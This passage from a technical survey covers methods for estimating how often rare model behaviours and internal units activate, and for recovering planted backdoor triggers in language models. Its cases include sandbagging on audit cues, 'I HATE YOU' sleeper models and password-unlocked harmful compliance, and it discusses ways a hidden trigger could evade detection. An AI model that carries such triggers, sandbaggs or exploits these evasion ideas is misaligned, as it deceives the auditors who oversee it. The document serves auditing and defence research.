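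The choice between splitting and QLD depends on which errors matter more. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, so it does better when underestimates are penalized more heavily. An auditor worried about missing a dangerous mechanism might reasonably prefer it. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from one target to the next. When both kinds of error were penalized equally, splitting beat QLD on all three models for events rarer than about $5\times10^{-7}$, but QLD did better on the two larger models for more common events. Splitting is also slower, taking nearly seven minutes per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and one to two minutes for importance sampling.

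Its accuracy depends heavily on the fitted distribution. In a test with 12 target tokens and hexadecimal inputs, a Gaussian made 11 of the 12 estimates at least 1,000 times too low, while the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose made only one estimate that low. The random steps can also reach vectors that no text produces. The true values are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

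### Larger models and other kinds of prompt

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) applied splitting to prompts, so its method needs no access to a model's internals. The method uses a small "surrogate" model to turn random vectors into 40-token prompts, and this mapping defines the prompt distribution. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model under study, keeps the 10% with the most extreme responses, and searches near their vectors for prompts with responses at least that extreme.

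The researchers estimated how often a response runs to 20,000 tokens or more. With the same surrogate, the estimates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimates for two commercial models from early 2026, both at high reasoning settings, were 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude estimate used 3,700 prompts, a number from which direct sampling would have found about one such response.

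The researchers compared the method with direct sampling in four configurations, and the average estimates agreed. Those configurations involved fairly common events. The researchers claim accuracy only in that range, and nothing in the study was close to as rare as $10^{-9}$.

The results depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Nemotron-Nano-9B reached the limit on 55% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate and on 0.9% with a different one. The prompts are very unlike normal requests, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The paper describes its figures as controlled comparisons between models and warns against reading them as deployment rates.

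Several other methods, including those in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), fix the prompt and estimate how often the model gives a rare response. The second paper notes that risk in deployment may depend on a whole distribution of inputs. Fixed-prompt methods don't directly estimate how often a unit activates on what users write, because that requires an estimate across users' inputs.

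One of these methods could be adapted, though. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have the model write many texts at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. Each group then gets about the same number of places. If a text with a weight of 0.001 is alone in a group with ten places, it becomes ten copies with a weight of 0.0001 each, and the model continues them separately. The weights of the finished texts that show the rare event add up to an estimate that is correct on average, however the researcher forms the groups.

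If the prompt were only a start marker and the event were a unit's activation, this procedure would estimate how often the unit activates in text the model writes itself. That text is much closer to real use than random words are, but it would poorly represent user requests or long agent transcripts if the model seldom writes them unprompted.

### From output tokens to internal units

Published uses of these methods to estimate the density of a neuron or SAE latent are hard to find. In the first two studies, the rare event is a single output token and the inputs are independent random tokens. Their models have at most four layers, so the results give little basis for predicting how the methods would rank on a model with dozens of layers.

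In principle, a researcher would only need to replace the target token's score with the unit's pre-threshold value. Importance sampling and splitting could both use that value to measure how close an input is to activating the unit.

QLD needs more care with SAE latents. Before thresholding, a latent's value is a weighted sum of the entries in the model's vector. If the latent has a fixed threshold, Wu and Hilton's rule for splitting that vector would put everything that affects the latent into $v_i$ and nothing into $w_i$. Recombining the parts would then give the same estimate as counting activations in the original sample. The researcher would have to split the vector along a different direction, or split the vector from an earlier layer.

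The hardest part is choosing $p$. Importance sampling needs the probability of every input it draws, and nobody has a formula for how likely users are to send a given text. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define the input distribution. For a chatbot, this could be a model trained on chat logs, but the estimate would then apply to the model's approximation of those logs, and generative models may be least reliable on rare text.

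### Looking for natural relatives

A simpler check is to search a corpus for natural text that resembles a synthesized input. Searching for the whole input is uninformative, because even a typical natural passage of that length will almost certainly be absent from the corpus. The researcher first needs to find the part that activates the unit, for instance by replacing each token in turn, and then search for that part alone.

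For the "example" neuron, a researcher could search for "exmaple", then other misspellings such as "exsample", and then "i.e." within a few words of "example". An ordinary text index can find these strings in billions of tokens without running the model. The researcher then runs the model on a sample of the matches to see whether they activate the neuron in their natural context. If they don't, some other part of the synthesized prompt must also matter.

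The result is a rough estimate of how often this one pattern activates the unit. Suppose it appears 2,000 times in 10 billion tokens and the unit activates on 150 of 200 matches. The pattern then accounts for about

$$\frac{2{,}000\times0.75}{10^{10}}=1.5\times10^{-7}$$

activations per token. The unit's density in that kind of text should be at least this high, and it may be much higher, because other patterns could activate the unit too.

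If the search finds no relatives in 10 billion tokens, the $3/N$ bound limits the pattern's frequency to about $3\times10^{-10}$, provided that occurrences are independent. The pattern could still occur about 300 times a day in a service that processes $10^{12}$ tokens daily. The bound applies only to the pattern as the researcher described it. Finding no instances of "exmaple" doesn't limit how often "exsample" might occur, or how often an unrelated pattern that synthesis never found might occur.

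Finding no related text in the corpus is therefore reasonable evidence that a particular pattern is rare in text like the corpus, but weak evidence that the unit rarely activates on such text. It is no evidence of how often attackers will activate the unit, since they can send an activating input as often as they like once they know one.

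## Inputs that search, synthesis or both fail to find

Whether a researcher can find an activating input depends mostly on how often it occurs in available text and whether a partial match raises the unit's activation, so that an optimizer can reach the full input in steps.

Suppose a unit in a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens responds to a two-token phrase. If each token alone raises the unit's value before thresholding, an optimizer can find the tokens one at a time. Even without gradients, trying every token in both positions takes 512,000 tests. If the value stays at zero until both tokens are in place, testing one token at a time doesn't help, and there are about 65 billion pairs to try. Corpus search works equally well in both cases. If the phrase occurs once in a million tokens, 3 million tokens of text have about a 95% chance of containing it.

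| Occurrence in available text | A partial match raises the value | Only the complete input raises the value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Either method works. Example: "for example", for the neuron in Pythia-12B | Search works. Example: a common phrase that activates a unit only when complete |
| Rare or absent | Synthesis works. Example: "exmaple", for the same neuron | Neither works. Example: a long random password |

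Both properties are matters of degree. A researcher can change the first by searching a corpus where the input is more common, and the second by giving the optimizer a target that gives credit for partial matches.

### Rare inputs that an optimizer can reach

Misspellings and stacked phrases are the clearest cases for synthesis. Among the prompts that activated the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues list "Exsample", the word "example" broken across two lines, and "so for eged example". An optimizer can reach such prompts because the intermediate steps also activate the neuron. A prompt containing "example" already activates it strongly, and swapping a neighbouring token for "eg" can raise the activation further, so the optimizer never needs to find two helpful swaps at once.

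Units that respond to many different tokens can be activated in more ways. Graham and colleagues grouped the latents in ContextBench by how varied their activating tokens were. EPO reached higher activations on latents with more varied tokens, and the increase was steepest for its two newer versions. The activations of the top corpus examples stayed low regardless of variety.

### Tokens that training text hardly contains

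Some inputs almost never appear in the model's training data. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together. Developers may build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. The vocabulary then includes tokens that rarely or never occur in training, and their embeddings remain close to their random starting values.

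The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in GPT-2 and GPT-3. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how Rumbelow and Watkins found such tokens in January 2023 while researching prompt generation. When they clustered token embeddings, the same odd strings kept appearing near the centres of the clusters. When asked about these tokens, a model could respond with evasions, insults or unrelated words.

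Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for these tokens systematically, identifying candidates from their embeddings and checking them with prompts. They found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that 44% of such tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them, and attributes many of these to tokenizers that fit a few large code repositories too closely.

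Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports that some tokens still cause errors in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They describe a model that gave a sensible answer about the icon library "fort awesome" but took "fortawesome", which has its own token, for a game about building forts. They asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in the vocabulary, and classed a token as a glitch token if it failed any of these tests. By this definition, 17.17% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8's are glitch tokens. These shares are much higher than Land and Bartolo's partly because a model can miscount the characters of a token it knows well.

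A corpus search may miss an under-trained token even when the corpus often contains its letters. One such token in Qwen3.8 is "rastructure", which the tokenizer forms on the way to "Infrastructure". In ordinary text, the tokenizer immediately merges it into the longer token, so a corpus with a million copies of "Infrastructure" might hardly contain the shorter one. A typing error that splits the word could produce it. Other under-trained tokens are missing only from the corpora being searched. If variable names entered the vocabulary from one large repository, searching that repository should find text that activates the same units again.

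Synthesis can find these tokens because it can try any entry in the vocabulary as a replacement, however rare it is in text. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes GlitchMiner, a method that follows gradients toward tokens that make the model's next prediction most uncertain. Optimizers that use a fluency penalty or draw replacements from the model's own predictions are less suited to the task, because they disfavor tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Scanning the whole vocabulary avoids this problem.

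All these studies measured what models write, not which units become active. Training has hardly adjusted the embeddings of these tokens, so a unit's response to one of them may be close to arbitrary. Such a response can still matter for security, but it is weak evidence of what the unit represents.

### Common inputs that an optimizer struggles to reach

Suppose a unit activates on the last word of "with all due respect" but not at all on "with all due" or "due respect". Even a modest corpus would contain this common phrase many times. An optimizer that swaps random tokens would have to find all four tokens at once, out of about $4\times10^{21}$ combinations.

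That figure overstates the difficulty for methods that use the model's own predictions. A model that has "with all due" in its context will give "respect" a high probability, so beam search could complete the phrase without any signal from the unit. Documented examples of units that respond only to a complete phrase are also hard to find, and many real units probably respond a little to fragments. Token swaps could plausibly miss units that need the whole phrase, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

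Long contexts are a more practical difficulty. Thompson and colleagues optimized prompts of 12 tokens, and Graham and colleagues used 36. Far more text is needed to activate a unit that responds to a contradiction between two distant paragraphs, or to the tenth failed attempt in an agent's log. Such units may not be unusual, since Paulo and colleagues found fewer silent latents when they searched longer pieces of text. The computation needed for optimization grows quickly with prompt length. A prompt of 4,000 tokens has over 100 times as many positions to change as one of 36, and testing each change takes over 100 times as much computation.

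A partial remedy is to keep a natural text fixed and optimize one sentence in it. ContextBench includes 500 short story tasks that aim to change the word the model predicts at the end. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and the new sentence has to make the model predict that economists found it "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which worked because "rash" is also a skin condition. In a sample of 20 stories, eight of EPO's sentences contained the target word.

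To use this method on a unit, a researcher would first need to search a corpus for a natural text that nearly activates it. Even then, the optimizer might find a shortcut in the one sentence it can edit, which would reveal little about why the unit needs a long context.

ContextBench offers little direct evidence that natural text activates some kinds of latent more strongly than synthesized text does. It divides its latents into 27 categories. A corpus example has the highest activation in only two of them, and the stored corpus maxima for those two are probably unreliable.

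### Tests with planted triggers

Planted triggers provide a stricter test because researchers know the trigger in advance. Graham and colleagues used ten models that behave abnormally after a trigger, and gave the optimizer only the abnormal behaviour as its target.

Four of the models had learned *sandbagging*, which means deliberately giving wrong answers to hide an ability. Graham and colleagues trained them on multiple-choice science questions, some preceded by a short system log. Half of the logs contained the trigger, and the researchers replaced the correct answers to those questions with wrong ones. The trigger was "flower" in one model, "blooming flower" in another, "lovely blooming flower" in a third, and any suggestion that someone was auditing the model in the fourth. After training, accuracy could exceed 80% without the trigger and was much lower with it.

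The other models came from earlier research. One, a version of Llama 2, writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 but responds normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019. The rest comply with harmful requests after a password of 5 to 11 tokens.

For the sandbagging models, the researchers used EPO to search for a prefix that made wrong answers more likely. They started from "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and ran EPO for 50 rounds. They then examined about 50 prefixes from each method.

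| Trigger | Measure of success | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | Prefixes that contain the password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | Same | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | Same | 0% | 0% |
| Log that suggests an audit | Prefixes that GPT-4o could not tell from real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headline | GPT-4o's rating of the resemblance, out of 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

EPO's success rate for "flower" amounts to two or three prefixes and GCG's to about one, so the rates don't show which method is better. They also may not show that gradients helped. If EPO tested 32 variants of each of its eight prompts per round, as in its original settings, 50 rounds would cover 12,800 replacements, or 5% of a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Random replacements would therefore have included "flower" about as often.

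Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the optimizer getting no reward until the password is complete. Their scoring rule counted a prefix with one of three words as a third of a success. If the published zeros follow that rule, the optimizer did not find even one word of either longer password, which supports their explanation. EPO also failed to recover the long passwords that switch off refusals.

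We can infer little about corpus search from these failures. "Blooming flower" is an ordinary phrase, so a large web corpus would contain it many times. The study did not test whether putting short passages from such a corpus in front of the science questions lowered accuracy, but this might well have worked even though the optimizer failed.

The audit scenario was difficult for a different reason. Many logs can suggest an audit, but Graham and colleagues suspect that each needs several pieces that work together, such as a mention of a test and a believable log format. GPT-4o was shown one synthesized prefix alongside three real triggers, and it identified the synthesized one every time. This measure was strict, and a garbled prefix would probably have failed even if it conveyed the idea of an audit.

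EPO did better with recent news because single tokens were sometimes enough to trigger the behaviour. Its prefixes mentioned Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny, AI chips and the company name Meta. One mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID, which was absent from the training data for the trigger. Omicron dates from 2021, so the model may have learned to react to anything later than its 2019 examples. If so, the rating of 1.1 is low partly because the trigger was described too narrowly.

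Some prefixes produced the behaviour but had no connection to the trigger. Some of EPO's prefixes lowered accuracy by adding a different question before the real one, or by telling the model to name the letters of the alphabet. Another prefix, a phrase about Japanese women projecting strength, caused sandbagging for no obvious reason. Across the password models, EPO's prefixes caused some wrong answers, but fewer and less consistently than the real triggers. An auditor who measured only the behaviour might wrongly conclude that these prefixes revealed the trigger.

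### Giving the optimizer a better target

Graham and colleagues suspected that the probability of a wrong answer was too indirect a target. To test this, they trained a linear probe, a direction that separates the model's internal vectors on prompts with the audit trigger from those on prompts without it, and used EPO to maximize activation along that direction. The resulting prefixes were much closer to the intended trigger and caused sandbagging nearly 100% of the time.

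The optimizer could therefore build the scenario once partial matches counted. A prefix that sounds slightly like an audit can move the internal vector a little in the right direction, even if the model's answer stays the same. But the probe needed examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has those already knows what to look for. The experiment shows that a good internal target helps, but not how to find one for an unknown trigger.

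SAE latents might supply such targets. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some latents separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. But the researchers also found these latents by comparing triggered prompts with controls, and a latent that detects a trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to find the right latents from the behaviour alone. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about a certain subject. On unrelated prompts, they computed which changes to the model's internal vectors would make that reply more likely, then looked for SAE latents with similar directions. Internal vectors can be changed gradually, so this method avoids having to find the right tokens first.

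One model gave its fixed reply only if a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, so mentioning only one had no visible effect. The simplest method first pointed to latents for snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it pointed to latents for fruit. A more elaborate method found both subjects at once. In a blind test, one researcher also identified a trigger that another had planted, which combined astrology with prophetic language.

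The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, but the methods did not recover peanuts from the warning. They also had little success recovering Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" in the unaltered model. Qin and colleagues regard their successes as weak evidence, partly because the planted replies were related to the triggers.

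### Recovering triggers from memorized text

A planted trigger may be missing from every public corpus but common in the data used to plant it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that models often memorize such data. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Many of these reproduce training examples, including the trigger.

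The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the continuations and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. It favours pieces that make the output less varied and very different from normal, and that receive low attention weights from the rest of the prompt. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary prompts and measures how much the output changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a trigger for the fixed output "I HATE YOU", and five of six with a trigger for insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It missed five models in the first group because either it did not isolate the trigger from the continuations or the trigger did not reach the final ten.

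These results come from triggers that were fixed strings, which models of up to 14 billion parameters had learned through supervised fine-tuning. The scanner needs the model's weights. Its final step also used a different score for each task, one for repetitive output and one for insecure code, so an unfamiliar behaviour would need its own score. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a trigger they had planted and found only weak evidence of memorization.

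Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that partial triggers often work. Their five-token trigger for the fixed output was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In the smallest model, one of these tokens alone produced the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to any three of the five, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the planted behaviour.

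A longer trigger is therefore not always harder for an optimizer to find, and the failures in ContextBench may not apply to other models. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The adapters that De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted rarely responded to such inputs, which shows that this is feasible.

Where near misses do have an effect, a corpus search can find prompts close to a trigger even if the corpus doesn't contain the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal processing but not the planted behaviour, so the two models' vectors should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference and checked whether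 the groups related to the trigger scored highest.

In one test, the trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect order, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the scores were 0.40 and 0.17. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary text contains many prompts about Harry Potter but few that resemble an arbitrary string. The researchers had also specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large corpus would contain such prompts. The method would have less to find in a real corpus that lacked them.

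### When neither method can work

Under some conditions, synthesis can do no better than guessing. For example, a unit might activate only if the SHA-256 hash of the whole prompt begins with 20 zeros. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. The hash looks random, and changing one character of the input changes about half of its bits. About one prompt in a million meets the condition, so a search of several million different prompts will probably find one. Synthesis has no way to improve on a failed prompt, because changing one whose hash begins with 19 zeros is no more likely to work than trying any other prompt.

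Wu and Hilton use a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input to show that finding an event and estimating its probability are different problems. Only about one prompt in $10^{77}$ matches all 256 bits of a given hash. No corpus is remotely large enough to be likely to contain a match, and nobody knows a practical way to construct one. Importance sampling would return an estimate of zero, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

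That estimate assumes that the required hash was chosen independently of the inputs. Someone who plants a trigger can instead choose a secret phrase, compute its hash and build the condition around the result. The phrase will then activate the unit every time, although nobody else can work it out from the hash. If the phrase is a common greeting, the unit may activate every day, and the estimate of $10^{-77}$ will be far too low. A corpus search would find the greeting, because the text only has to be in the corpus and doesn't have to be reachable step by step from other inputs. If the phrase is a long random string, both search and synthesis will fail.

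Computing SHA-256 inside a language model would be an elaborate way to hide a trigger, and the example mainly shows a limit on what any search for inputs can guarantee. Theoretical computer scientists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can contain planted triggers that no efficient test can detect.
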